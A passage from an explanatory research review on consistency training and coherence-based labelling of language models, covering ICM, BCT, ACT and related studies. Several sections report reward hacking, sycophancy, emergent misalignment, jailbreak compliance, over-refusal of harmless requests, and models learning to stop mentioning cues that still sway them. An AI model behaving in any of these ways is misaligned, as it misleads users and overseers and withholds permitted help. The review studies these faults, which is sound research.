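| Same relation | New photographs with a swapped object (Lin and colleagues) | Joint reward solved 4.6 to 7.4 points more sets than the same method with separate rewards |
| Same relation | Writing and checking text in styles not used in training (Li and colleagues) | Agreement rose from 66 to 87 per cent; the test did not cover accuracy |
| Same relation | Scheduling puzzles of new lengths (Alam and Rastogi) | Rewarding the sequence raised correct numbers from 68 to 74 per cent |
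| New relation | Paraphrased questions, after training on follow-up questions (Chen and colleagues) | Consistency rose from 73.7 to 77.1 per cent |
| New domain | Seven unseen question-answering datasets (Chen and colleagues) | Accuracy rose on four and fell on three |
| New domain | Science questions with a misleading passage (Lin and colleagues) | 78.7 per cent with joint reward, 79.6 with separate rewards |
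| New domain | Eight general image benchmarks (Lin and colleagues) | Joint reward was higher in 8 of 14 comparisons, by 0.7 points on average over all 14 |

The two rows comparing joint and separate rewards in a new domain are the most informative, because only the reward differed. On the science questions, training raised scores well above the untrained model's 62.2 per cent, but separate rewards did at least as well as joint ones. On the image benchmarks, most of the joint reward's small average gain came from O3-Bench, where it added 6.9 points at low resolution and 2.9 at full resolution. Without O3-Bench, the two methods score almost the same.

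Transfer to a new relation between answers, the middle distance, has the least evidence, though it matters most for higher-level reasoning. A model that had learned to use principles should handle such a relation. For example, after learning to keep its decisions consistent with its principles, it should also notice when two principles conflict. The paraphrase result shows that agreement can carry over to a new relation, but it doesn't show whether the answers were right. A better test would train two models on the same contrast sets, one with joint rewards and one with separate rewards, and compare their accuracy on questions whose answers imply one another.

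## Can agreement among answers guide training where there is no answer key?

Some questions have no answer key, such as whether a hospital should draw lots for its last ventilator. For these, researchers have tried using agreement among a model's own answers to decide which answers to train on. This often works about as well as training on human labels, provided the model has already learned the concept behind the labels well. But agreement gives little reason to prefer one coherent set of answers to another.

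### Labels that predict one another

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduced Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which labels a dataset without human help. It uses a pretrained model, which has learned to predict text but has not been trained on human preferences. Each item in the dataset is a claim, such as "response A is more helpful and harmless than response B", which the method labels true or false.

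Let *D* be the whole set of claims *x<sub>i</sub>* with their labels *y<sub>i</sub>*. The main part of the score measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others:

$$\mathcal{P}(D)=\sum_i \log P_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i,\; D\setminus (x_i,y_i)\big).$$

To compute each term, the researchers put the other labelled claims in the model's prompt. The sum is high when all the labels seem to follow one concept. It is also high when every label is "true", since such labels are easy to predict. The full score therefore subtracts *I(D)*, a count of contradictions:

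$$U(D)=\alpha\,\mathcal{P}(D)-\mathcal{I}(D).$$

The rules for contradictions are simple. For instance, response A can't be better than B if B is better than A. The number α sets the weight of predictability.

Four claims about the scarcity questions show how the score works:

1. Drawing lots is a better answer to the ventilator question than choosing the likelier survivor.
2. Choosing the likelier survivor is a better answer than drawing lots.
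3. Equal funding is a better answer to the charity question than saving the most lives.
4. Saving the most lives is a better answer than equal funding.

Claims 1 and 2 can't both be true, and neither can claims 3 and 4. The table uses invented probabilities and sets α to 1. The sum counts each contradictory pair twice, once in each order.

| Labels for claims 1 to 4 | Principle | Probability of each label, given the others | Predictability | Contradictions | Score |
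|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, true, false, true | Save the most lives | 0.90 | −0.42 | 0 | −0.42 |
| True, false, true, false | Treat claims equally | 0.80 | −0.89 | 0 | −0.89 |
| True, false, false, true | Mixed | 0.30 | −4.82 | 0 | −4.82 |
| True, true, true, true | None | 0.95 | −0.21 | 4 | −4.21 |

Both coordinated sets score far above the mixed one, a preference that adding separate scores cannot express. In Wen and colleagues' example, the claims compare lying with honesty, and cheating on software tests with writing correct code. The reversed labels would also be consistent with each other, but a pretrained model assigns them a much lower probability.

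The number of possible label sets doubles with every claim, so ICM searches instead of trying them all:

1. Give random labels to a few claims, usually eight.
2. Pick another claim and give it the label that the model finds most likely in light of the existing labels.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, try the consistent combinations for that pair and keep the best.
4. Accept the change if the total score rises. If the score falls by *d*, accept it anyway with probability *e*<sup>−*d*/*T*</sup>, where the "temperature" *T* starts at 10 and has a minimum of 0.01.
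5. Repeat, returning to some labelled claims, and then fine-tune the model on the result.

The search accepts a fall of 1 about 90 per cent of the time at a temperature of 10, and almost never at 0.01.

The repairs in step 3 matter because the penalty can be weak. Wen and colleagues normally start with α at 50. At that value, the contradictory all-true set in the table would score about −14, higher than the life-saving set at −21. The researchers found that maximising the score without repairs left many contradictions.

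Chance can also decide which principle the final labels follow. If the first random label marks drawing lots as better, the most likely label for the charity claim will probably favour equal funding. Once all four labels favour equality, each is the most likely one given the other three, and the search stays there even though the life-saving set scores higher. On a test of common misconceptions, accuracy fell only moderately when all the starting labels were wrong, because the search corrected many of them. However, those questions have right answers, and a model that has partly learned them can steer the search away from the wrong labels.

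ICM compares labels as a set only while choosing them. The model then trains on one claim at a time. Separate labels are enough for training because the search has already chosen one set.

### Results against human labels

Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models on labels from different sources. The table gives accuracy on new examples, in per cent.

| Task | Benchmark's correct labels | Human labels | GPT-4o's labels | ICM labels |
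|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to maths problems | 78.1 | – | 75.1 | 77.0 |
| Recognising common misconceptions | 92.0 | – | 81.9 | 90.9 |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | – | 65.5 | 65.2 | 68.0 |
| Guessing an author's gender | 80.5 | – | 77.0 | 79.7 |

On the third task, which comes closest to a matter of judgement, ICM beat human labels by 2.5 points. ICM may have won partly because its labels were less noisy, since each human training label came from one person, while the test used the majority view of four people. On the gender task, which the researchers chose because models are much better at it than people, human annotators were right only 60 per cent of the time.

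Wen and colleagues also prompted models with labels that were as accurate overall as ICM's but had errors in random places. These models always did worse than those prompted with ICM's labels. The researchers suspect that ICM's labels, including the wrong ones, better fit the model's own understanding of the task.

The largest test involved Claude 4 Sonnet. ICM labelled 5,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers trained a reward model on those labels, then used it to train an assistant. On average, another Anthropic reward model scored this assistant the same as one trained with Anthropic's production-grade human labels, with better results on chat and safety and worse ones on maths and code. In a direct test of the two Sonnet reward models, the one trained on 5,000 human labels did better on average than the one trained on ICM's labels.

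### Why it works, and when it fails

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, trace the guidance to pretraining. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the log of its joint probability, computed one answer at a time:

$$\chi=\log P(a_1\mid s_1)+\log P(a_2\mid s_2,a_1)+\dots$$

Maximising coherence favours sets of answers that are easy to compress using the probabilities a model assigns. Qiu and colleagues prove that, among methods of this kind, the best worst-case guarantee of accuracy comes from the probabilities closest to the process that generates the correct answers. A pretrained model is the best practical approximation of that process, so coherence should favour correct answers only to the extent that the model's probabilities already do.

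ICM uses a variant of this measure, and the two give very different results on the scarcity questions. Suppose a model chooses the likelier survivor 80 per cent of the time and lots 20 per cent, then gives the matching charity answer 95 per cent of the time, whichever it chose. The life-saving pair has a joint probability of 0.76 and the egalitarian pair 0.19, a ratio of four to one. ICM in effect multiplies the probability of each answer given the other, which gives 0.94 for the life-saving pair and 0.78 for the egalitarian one. ICM therefore scores the two principles almost equally as long as the answers match, while joint probability favours the common view. Qiu and colleagues connect this to a dispute about reflective equilibrium, in which some philosophers worry that letting beliefs support each other in both directions is circular.

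Neither measure can find a standard that the model doesn't already associate with the task. Wen and colleagues showed this by inventing a preference for poems that mention the sun. When they asked for the better poem in each pair, ICM matched that preference no better than guessing. So a developer with an unusual principle for allocating ventilators would first have to teach the model the principle, perhaps by midtraining on documents about it.

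The model may also associate the task with the wrong feature. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several methods that use no labels. They included a method related to ICM that takes less compute, but not ICM itself. This method labels examples, puts those labels in its prompt and labels the examples again. When they asked whether political statements were factually correct, nearly every method, including this one, produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their truth.

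In another test, the methods had to pick which of two maths solutions was correct, and the prompt mentioned a character who agreed with one of them, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation mostly changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2, so the size of the loss seems to depend on how much the feature stands out to the model. Agreement with the user probably stands out in a dialogue too, so training on labels chosen for coherence could consistently reward sycophancy.

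Canavan and colleagues also mixed maths solutions with political value claims. A good method would be confident about the maths and give the value claims scores near the middle. The researchers measured how much of the variation in scores came from the maths. A result of 50 per cent would mean that scores for the two kinds of claim were equally spread out, and every method without full supervision stayed below 60 per cent. They acknowledge that the mixture is artificial, but the result suggests that a confident label does not indicate that a question has an agreed answer.

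### Different labels for different groups

People in different countries often disagree about values, so one coherent set of labels would misrepresent many of them. In *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) ran ICM separately for each group. A pretrained Llama 3.1 70B labelled whether each answer represented a given group, such as Nigerians. The labelled answers then served as examples in the prompt of a chat version of the same model, which answered new questions on the group's behalf. The chat model's weights didn't change, so the experiment tests whether the labels are useful as guidance but not what happens when a model trains on them.

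| Test | With ICM labels | With human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Survey answers from 13 countries | 71.7% | 71.2% |
| Survey answers by US political affiliation | 81.9% | 81.0% |
| Preferred style of reply | 78.7% | 79.2% |
| Open-ended political answers (scale of 0 to 5) | 4.29 | 4.44 |

Mahbub and colleagues repeated the comparison with equally accurate but less coherent labels, which they made by changing ICM's labels at random. Scores fell by about eight points on both surveys, and on the survey of countries the examples became no more useful than none. This is good evidence that labels can help through their relation to one another. It doesn't show that the labels follow a moral principle, since "coherent" here means predictable to one model. ICM's mistakes tend to fit the model's predictions, and random mistakes may simply disrupt those predictions more.

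The coherent labels also made the model more consistent across conversations. When the researchers asked about the two possible answers to a survey question in separate prompts, the model accepted exactly one of them more often with ICM labels than with human labels.

Results varied widely between countries. Turkey and Jordan gained a lot over a prompt with no examples, Nigeria and Russia had no significant gain, and Brazil did worse. For the three countries with the lowest scores, Mahbub and colleagues added four human labels per country. They divided the questions into four parts for testing, replaced the label ICM was least certain about in each part with the true label (apparently the majority answer in the survey), and ran ICM again with that label fixed. The table compares this with other ways of choosing the four questions.

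| How the questions were chosen | Britain | Indonesia | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICM's least certain labels | 76% | 61% | 70% |
| Active learning, a standard selection method | 72% | 54% | 37% |
| At random | 61% | 54% | 42% |

Mahbub and colleagues report a 33 per cent gain in accuracy for Nigeria. They also describe the gain as more than thirty points from "a roughly even baseline", but the final accuracy of 70 per cent better fits a relative gain of 33 per cent from about 53 per cent. Accuracy improved modestly for Indonesia and substantially for Britain. The other countries showed no statistically significant change.

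If Nigeria did start near 53 per cent, four labels on random questions made its result worse. This could happen if a fixed label can push the search from one coherent set of answers to another, as the first random label did in the ventilator example, but it would be strange if each label only corrected one answer. One label could then correct or spoil many answers, depending on how well it was chosen. The researchers used a single random seed for these comparisons, so the size of the Nigerian gain is uncertain. The coherence score fell as accuracy rose, so the most coherent labels had not been the most accurate.

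### One rule at a time, or all of them together

Training on coordinated answers also requires a consistent judge. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, found that models judge a rule differently when other rules appear beside it. In one case, a user asked whether melatonin was safe for a 10-year-old, and the assistant replied that it was generally considered safe and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged this reply as breaking a rule against giving regulated advice, but found no violations when the same rule was part of a longer list.

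The researchers used 57 rules, simplified from OpenAI's Model Spec, and 500 conversations. Six judge models answered "yes", "unsure" or "no" when asked whether a conversation broke the rules, which count as 1, ½ and 0. Breaking any one rule counts as breaking the whole set. If *Y<sub>C</sub>(s)* is the verdict on all the rules for conversation *s*, and *Y<sub>i</sub>(s)* is the verdict on rule *i* in a separate prompt, the judge is inconsistent when

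$$Y_C(s)\neq \max_i Y_i(s).$$

With two rules, judges were inconsistent in roughly 10 to 30 per cent of conversations, compared with 40 to 80 per cent with all 57.

Some of this growth comes from the measure itself, because each added rule gives the judge another chance to contradict itself. If a judge were always right about the whole set but wrongly reported a violation in 2 per cent of its separate verdicts, it would contradict itself on 4 per cent of conversations that break no rules when there are two rules, and on 68 per cent when there are 57. The results for individual rules are harder to explain as noise. Depending on the judge, verdicts changed significantly for 65 to 79 per cent of the rules, and they were almost always more lenient when the judge saw the full list.

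Leniency can be appropriate. Some of the largest changes involved style rules, such as "Be creative", and a judge who sees only that rule may apply it to conversations where creativity is irrelevant. But judges also became more lenient about rules that the Model Spec treats as firm limits, including one on acting only within an agreed scope.

When a judge gave its 57 individual verdicts and its overall verdict in the same response, they almost always agreed. Disagreements appeared when it gave them in response to separate prompts, which resembles the difference between consistency within a dialogue and consistency across conversations. A judge that has to consider a whole dialogue's accuracy, tone and coordination together might likewise excuse contradictions that it would catch if asked about them alone.

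Liao and colleagues then trained one judge, Gemma 4 31B, with GRPO. They first had it judge each rule separately, twice per rule, and used those verdicts to estimate the overall verdict that would follow from them. During training, the judge's reward for an overall verdict was the estimated probability that it matched the one implied by the individual verdicts. Extra rewards covered the format, and a penalty discouraged the judge from changing its individual verdicts instead of its overall one.

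On held-out conversations, inconsistency fell from 70.9 to 37.5 per cent. The trained judge changed 36.4 per cent of its overall verdicts but only 3.7 per cent of its verdicts on individual rules. Its reasoning also grew from about 1,600 to 2,200 tokens. Training can therefore make a judge apply many rules together much as it applies them one by one. The results don't show whether the new verdicts are better, because the rules come with no correct answers. Liao and colleagues say that training the individual verdicts to match the overall one would be "equally valid", so a developer has to decide which kind of verdict to trust.

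Rewriting the rules helped too. An automated process revised them to remove ambiguity, and the researchers tested the two best versions on 500 held-out conversations with an unchanged judge. Under the new rules, 17.8 and 21.4 per cent of cases changed from inconsistent to consistent, while 4.0 per cent became inconsistent. Both versions added explicit priorities and exceptions.

### From multiple choice to free text

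Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen (2026), in *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation*, trained models directly on agreement among their answers. They wanted to keep a model from recommending Shakespeare to a British user who writes in English but Cervantes when the same user writes in Spanish. They asked models everyday cultural questions in eight languages and took the most common answer as the preferred one, provided at least two languages chose it and no other answer tied with it. If a model answered differently in one language, that answer became the rejected one. For languages that already agreed, they picked another option at random as the rejected answer, and then trained on all the pairs with DPO.

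If a model favored drawing lots on the ventilator question in five languages and favored the patient more likely to survive in the other three, training with this method would push all eight answers toward drawing lots. Like the filter described earlier, the method reinforces the model's existing habit.

The researchers measured agreement with a version of Fleiss's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement rose from 0.31 to 0.41 for Qwen2.5 3B, from 0.41 to 0.48 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.58 to 0.66 for Gemma 2 27B. All the training used multiple-choice questions, but when the researchers removed the options and let the models answer freely, the trained models still agreed more across languages in 29 of 30 comparisons. The consistency carried over to a new format, though the test covered the same kind of question and the same relation between answers. The test had only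 79 underlying questions, which appeared in several multiple-choice versions.

Of the three models, Llama lost the most from training for consistency. When told a user's nationality, it gave the answer associated with that country 49.9 per cent of the time before training and 43.1 per cent after. Its accuracy on questions about the countries in the training data fell from 69.8 to 62.0 per cent. A variant with a softer definition of consensus recovered most of both losses. The other two models lost at most 2.5 points on these tests.

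Free-text answers can agree with one another and still differ from the model's multiple-choice answers. In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2025) compared the values models express in short and long answers. They gave ten models from five families everyday dilemmas, such as whether to confront a friend who keeps eating your food. In the short version, the model only picked an action, and the researchers estimated which of 301 values its choices favoured. In the long version, the model wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with those it considered most important, and the researchers treated values that appeared earlier as stronger preferences.

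The two sets of values were only weakly correlated. Models with alignment training were somewhat more consistent than their pretrained versions. The values in lists of five arguments matched those in longer lists less well than the longer lists matched each other. Part of the gap may come from the different measurements, because a model can choose an action for one reason and still open an essay with another. The models also had fewer than 10 billion parameters, so current models may be more stable.

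Even so, training on short answers may not change what a model says in long ones. It might learn to answer "lots" and "equal funding" consistently, yet still begin a long discussion of scarce resources with the importance of saving lives. A dataset of coordinated answers should therefore vary the length of its answers as well as their subject, and count a conflict between a short verdict and a long explanation as a contradiction.

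### How far good behaviour spreads without a reward for agreement

Training that scores each answer separately can also have broad effects. In the OpenAI study *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues trained a model on synthetic conversations meant to encourage fifteen traits, including truthfulness, caution and applying fair standards. The conversations covered twelve domains, such as health, law and engineering. Each conversation had its own criteria for a good response, and the reward, as described, doesn't compare answers across conversations. The conversations made up 5 per cent of the training data, and the rest was OpenAI's standard mixture for reinforcement learning. A baseline model received the same amount of training on the standard mixture alone.

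The trained model did better than the baseline on 44 of 53 tests of alignment, safety and health, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, as were three declines. In a stricter test of transfer, the special conversations covered only health, and the resulting model still did better on 17 of 19 tests. Its score on impossible coding tasks, which can lead models to cheat, rose from 13.6 to 40.0 per cent.

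To test whether the conversations or the rewards caused the improvement, the researchers trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions. This model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, while the model rewarded for beneficial traits improved on seven. Studies of dialogue training usually lack this kind of control. The comparison shows that changing only what the labels reward can change behaviour far from the training data, which is encouraging for the idea of rewarding coordination.

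It also offers a strong alternative to that idea. The model trained on beneficial traits scored 76.2 per cent on graduate-level science questions, compared with 71.5 for the baseline, and 30.5 per cent on a software engineering test, compared with 23.4 for the baseline. So if a model reasoned better after training on coordinated answers, the improvement could come from rewarding good judgement in each answer, and agreement among the answers might add nothing.

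Jagadeesh and colleagues suggest that the training strengthens general traits that affect many kinds of behaviour. Across OpenAI's models, scores on different alignment tests were correlated more than chance would predict, but only weakly, at 0.11 on average. Some of the change was caution, as the share of refusals rose from 13.2 to 23.9 per cent on the alignment tests and from 1.5 to 2.7 per cent in everyday chats. Refusals don't explain most of the improvement, though, because the trained model also did better on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers compared only cases in which neither model refused.

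These tests mostly check whether a model behaves well in one situation at a time, so they don't measure whether its answers to related questions are coordinated.

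## When does training for consistency make a model worse?

Consistency training can make a model worse if it reinforces bad behaviour or teaches the model to ignore a detail that matters. It works well when the model already gives a good answer but gives a worse one if something irrelevant is added to the prompt.

### Training a model to ignore irrelevant cues

Bias-augmented consistency training, or BCT, comes from Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*. It has three steps:

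1. Ask the model a plain question, such as "What is 2+2?", and keep its answer, "4".
2. Add a misleading cue to the question, such as "A math expert usually answers 5."
3. Fine-tune the model to give its original answer to the version with the cue.

If *y* is the starting model's answer to the clean prompt, the loss is

$$-\log \pi_\theta\big(y \mid x_{\text{with cue}}\big).$$

The method needs no answer key, because the training target is the model's own output. In the ventilator case, the cue could be a user's remark about disliking lotteries. When Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5-Turbo on one kind of cue, biased reasoning fell by 86 per cent on new tasks and by an average of 37 per cent for kinds of cue not in the training data.

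*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) adds a second method, activation consistency training (ACT). Activations are the numbers a model computes as it processes a prompt. ACT penalises the squared difference between the activations for the prompt with the cue and those for the clean prompt, over the text that both prompts share at the end. The idea came from a test on Gemma 2 2B. When the researchers copied the clean activations into the model as it processed a prompt with a cue, it resisted the user's wrong suggestion 86 per cent of the time, up from 49.

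They compared both methods with DPO, which trained the model to prefer its answer to the clean prompt over its answer to the prompt with the cue. The table gives percentages. A jailbreak wraps a harmful request in text, such as a role-play, meant to stop the model from refusing.

| Training | Gemma 3 27B resists a wrong suggestion | Gemini 2.5 Flash resists a wrong suggestion | Gemini 2.5 Flash complies with jailbreaks | Gemini 2.5 Flash answers harmless requests that look harmful |
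|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 86.0 | 67.8 | 98.1 |
| BCT | 79.5 | 89.2 | 2.9 | 73.1 |
| ACT | 80.1 | 86.7 | 52.2 | 95.2 |
| DPO | 72.5 | 73.0 | 3.5 | 63.8 |

BCT nearly eliminated the jailbreaks, but the model also began to refuse about a quarter of the harmless requests. The test included only 105 harmless requests, and milder training settings led to fewer of these refusals. DPO made Gemini more sycophantic, although it was the best method on the smallest model tested. So turning the same consistent behaviour into preference pairs doesn't guarantee the same result.

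In a post about the work, Irpan, Turner and colleagues suggest that alignment may sometimes be a matter of "saying the same thing across situations" rather than exactly the right thing. This relies on the model's usual answer being good, and they trained only on prompts the model already handled safely.

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) extended BCT to four more problems. In one, a user rejects the model's answers up to 20 times in a row, and Gemma 3 27B's replies begin to sound distressed. BCT almost eliminated these distressed-sounding replies, but ACT and two other methods that match a model's internal states made the problem worse than it was without training. Training for consistency can therefore help or harm, depending on what it holds constant.

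BCT can also make a model worse in a less visible way, by teaching it to stop mentioning a cue that still influences it. This can happen because BCT trains the model to copy the whole clean answer, which never mentions the cue. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, found this in both models they tested, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B. When a cue had changed a model's answer to the suggested one, the model mentioned the cue much less often after BCT.

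Their alternative rewards only the final choice. If a model picks the suggested option 40 per cent of the time with the cue and 5 per cent without it, training lowers the 40 per cent towards 5 and does not constrain the reasoning. This reduced the models' tendency to follow cues not used in training at least as much as BCT did, and the models still mentioned those cues. A dataset of coordinated dialogues could cause similar concealment. If the assistant never acknowledges a tension between two answers in the preferred dialogues, a model trained on them may learn to omit such tensions rather than resolve them.

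### What happens when the starting model is flawed

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested consistency training on models with known faults. They fine-tuned open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters to produce 108 flawed ones, each with one of four faults:

- Reward hacking, in which a model passes a test without doing the task, for example by writing a program that contains the expected outputs.
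- Emergent misalignment, or broad misbehaviour after training on a narrow kind of bad example, which here was risky financial advice.
- Sycophancy, in which a model confirms a user's wrong answer to a problem about greatest common divisors. The training examples contained only users who were right, but the models learned to confirm wrong answers too.
- A spurious correlation, in which a model rates a restaurant review as positive because it mentions the ambiance.

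Each flawed model then went through one of seven kinds of consistency training. The table shows the average percentage-point change in three of the faults for models of up to 20 billion parameters. The last row is a control with no comparison or agreement between answers.

| Method | What the model learns to reproduce | Reward hacking | Emergent misalignment | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-confidence | The most probable of its three answers | −2.8 | 0.0 | +4.2 |
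| Diverse decoding | The best of three answers generated in different ways, as ranked by another model | −27.7 | +0.2 | −1.7 |
| Multi-view consistency | Answers that keep their meaning in another format | −2.0 | −1.4 | +4.2 |
| Self-refinement | Its own revision of a draft | −11.6 | −5.3 | +7.8 |
| Self-rewarding | Its answer, with its own score attached | −1.5 | −1.9 | +6.0 |
| ACT | Its activations for the clean prompt | −55.2 | −17.2 | +18.8 |
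| BCT | Its answer to the clean prompt | −48.5 | −17.5 | +10.0 |
| Greedy self-training (control) | One answer, built from the likeliest word at each step | −7.1 | −0.8 | −0.7 |

Across all seven methods, reward hacking fell in 63 per cent of runs and emergent misalignment in 72 per cent, but sycophancy fell in only 25 per cent. The spurious correlation fell in half of the runs, as it would by chance. Africa and Mani report 602 runs in total, but their results for the four faults add up to 682, apparently because ACT and BCT had 80 runs each and the total includes only 80 for the two together.

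Results varied widely around the averages. Diverse decoding, for example, reduced reward hacking by 27.7 points on average, with a standard deviation of 28.6. ACT and BCT produced large reductions, but some models may have stopped cheating because they had lost most of their general ability. An appendix gives these two methods average MMLU scores of 28 and 26 per cent, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing, while the other five methods average about 52 per cent. However, the appendix's various averages are hard to reconcile.

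Nor did the models become safer in general. On StrongREJECT, a test of compliance with harmful requests, the average score rose from 0.003 to 0.113, and it rose in 489 of 494 runs. (One passage in the appendix treats this as an improvement, but higher scores on this test mean more harmful compliance.)

### Selection or self-training?

Africa and Mani first offer a mathematical explanation. Several of the methods generate *k* answers, score them and keep the highest. Let η(*s*) be the probability that an answer with score *s* shows the fault:

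$$\eta(s)=P(\text{fault}\mid \text{score}=s).$$

They prove that if η rises with the score, keeping the highest-scoring answer makes the fault more common, and this effect grows with *k*. If η falls with the score, the fault becomes rarer, and if η is flat, selection has no effect.

Suppose half of a model's answers score high and half score low, and 80 per cent of the high-scoring answers are sycophantic, compared with 40 per cent of the low-scoring ones. A single answer is sycophantic 60 per cent of the time. If we sample three answers and keep the one with the highest score, it is a high-scoring answer seven times in eight, so it is sycophantic 75 per cent of the time.

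However, the rate of the fault usually varied by less than 10 points between the lowest and highest scores, which is too little to explain the changes after training. In one set of runs on reward hacking, self-rewarding worked best with a single answer per prompt, when there were no alternatives to choose between. It reduced the fault by 22 per cent with one answer and not at all with eight.

Africa and Mani therefore attribute most of the effect to a shift in the training distribution. The answers used as labels differ from the model's usual output in style and content, and fine-tuning on them changes the model even if nobody has selected the better answers. Greedy self-training supports this explanation, because it reduced reward hacking in 70 per cent of runs and emergent misalignment in 80 per cent, about as often as the consistency methods did.

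The pattern for sycophancy was different. Greedy self-training left it almost unchanged on average, while four of the five methods that generate labels increased it, so something about scoring, filtering or revising answers seems to contribute. The mechanism in the proof can't be the only cause, because the curves for sycophancy were also flat, and because self-refinement, which increased sycophancy the most of the five, revises a draft instead of choosing between answers. In direct comparisons, only multi-view consistency differed from the control by a statistically significant amount. The control also generated its answers without randomness, unlike most of the other methods, and this could explain part of the gap.

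Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training weakens brittle faults and strengthens stable ones. Sycophantic replies followed a fixed pattern of validation and praise, whereas reward hacking took many forms. Labels produced by an 8-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter one differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. Exploratory runs on the 70-billion-parameter models complicate this explanation, because reward hacking rose in all ten, by 23 points on average, and emergent misalignment fell in all ten. Reward hacking may be more stable in larger models, but each condition was run only once.

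### Why the 2025 results look different

The increase in sycophancy depended heavily on the starting model. On average, the five label-generating methods raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in Llama 3.1 8B without instruction tuning and lowered it by 0.2 points in the instruction-tuned version. Most assistants are instruction-tuned, so the larger figure probably overstates the danger for them. It is more relevant to developers who apply consistency training to a base model before instruction tuning.

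Africa and Mani attribute the difference between their findings and those of Irpan and colleagues to the starting models. Irpan and colleagues began with ordinary models, whose answers to clean prompts were usually not sycophantic, so training spread this good behaviour to prompts with cues. The flawed models were already sycophantic, so their own answers often contained the fault.

This explanation fits the label-generating methods better than it fits BCT. In the paper's example, the clean prompt just asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 and includes no user opinion, so an answer could be wrong but hardly sycophantic. BCT's increase in sycophancy was also not statistically significant, since sycophancy fell in 7 of its 20 runs. ACT's increase was significant, but the explanation doesn't account for it well either.

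All seven methods train a model on its own outputs or activations, whereas preference data can bring in outside judgement. If a model gives in to the user in every answer it generates, choosing among those answers can't remove the fault. But a preference pair can include a dialogue, written by a person, in which the assistant politely holds its position.

However, outside judgement has to target the fault to correct it. Africa and Mani also tested a separate reward model that chose among the flawed models' answers. Sycophancy still rose in 18 of 20 runs, though only by 1.5 points on average. A reward model trained on ordinary preferences may not penalise agreement strongly, or there may have been no better answer to choose. A judge of whole dialogues would need explicit instructions to mark down consistent sycophancy, and some non-sycophantic dialogues to choose from.

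### Three ways a consistent dialogue can be worse

The scarcity questions show how a judge who looks only for consistency could choose the wrong dialogue. The table gives invented pairs.

| Failure | Dialogue that consistency alone favours | Better dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Standing by an early mistake | Lots, "because numbers should never count"; equal funding, although one treatment would save a thousand times as many lives; "numbers should never count" | The same first answer; most lives, with an admission that the first reason was too sweeping; a principle that covers both cases |
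| Vague answers | "It depends on the circumstances", three times | Lots; most lives, because money can be divided; a principle that includes this difference |
| Ignoring a real difference | Lots for the ventilator; lots again, so that one disease gets all the charity's money; "always draw lots" | Lots for the ventilator; a division of the charity's money; "draw lots only for what can't be divided" |

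#### Standing by an early mistake

Errors in a conversation tend to persist. In *ThReadMed-QA*, GPT-5 was wrong 38.6 per cent of the time after a wrong answer and 6.3 per cent after a correct one. For the other four models, a wrong answer was 1.9 to 4.2 times as likely after an error. In *TurnBench-MS* (2025), a benchmark of reasoning over several rounds, a model that had reached a wrong conclusion was wrong again in the next round 65 to 70 per cent of the time, and nearly always by the fifth. Some conversations are harder throughout, so these figures don't prove that the first error caused the later ones.

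Planting an error gives better evidence. Imran and colleagues inserted a wrong answer as the model's own first reply, then asked the model to reason through the question without relying on it. Training GPT-OSS-20B with BCT on a different cue made it significantly more likely to settle on the planted answer. This was the only cue in the experiment that took more than one turn, so a method that reduces sycophancy within a single prompt may make a model more stubborn in a dialogue. Imran and colleagues' rate-matching method reduced bias on average over the five untrained cues, which included this one. But under that method an earlier answer is something to ignore, and a model meant to coordinate its answers has to take earlier ones into account.

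In their study of contextual inertia, Chen and colleagues distinguish earlier answers that are plainly wrong from ones that seem correct but mislead the model later. The answer "Numbers should never count" is one of the misleading ones.

One remedy is to rank a justified revision above a defence of the mistake, as in the labelling scheme described earlier. Nobody seems to have tested this on whole dialogues about contested questions, but researchers have tried related training where answers can be checked. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports that models repeat their mistakes more as a conversation gets longer. Reinforcement learning with planted errors improved performance by 43 to 60 per cent over the same kind of training without them.

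A model that learns only to abandon its earlier answers may give in to any objection. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) addresses this by generating branching dialogues and scoring each turn by how many correct answers follow from it. The resulting preference pairs train a model to accept good corrections and resist bad ones. Applying this method to the ventilator question would require a judge that evaluates reasons instead of a count of correct answers. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) describes a tool that uses signs of failure to estimate which earlier step was invalid and then selectively repairs it. Developers might use a similar tool to write dialogues that contain a justified revision, though that too is untested.

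#### Vague answers that cannot conflict

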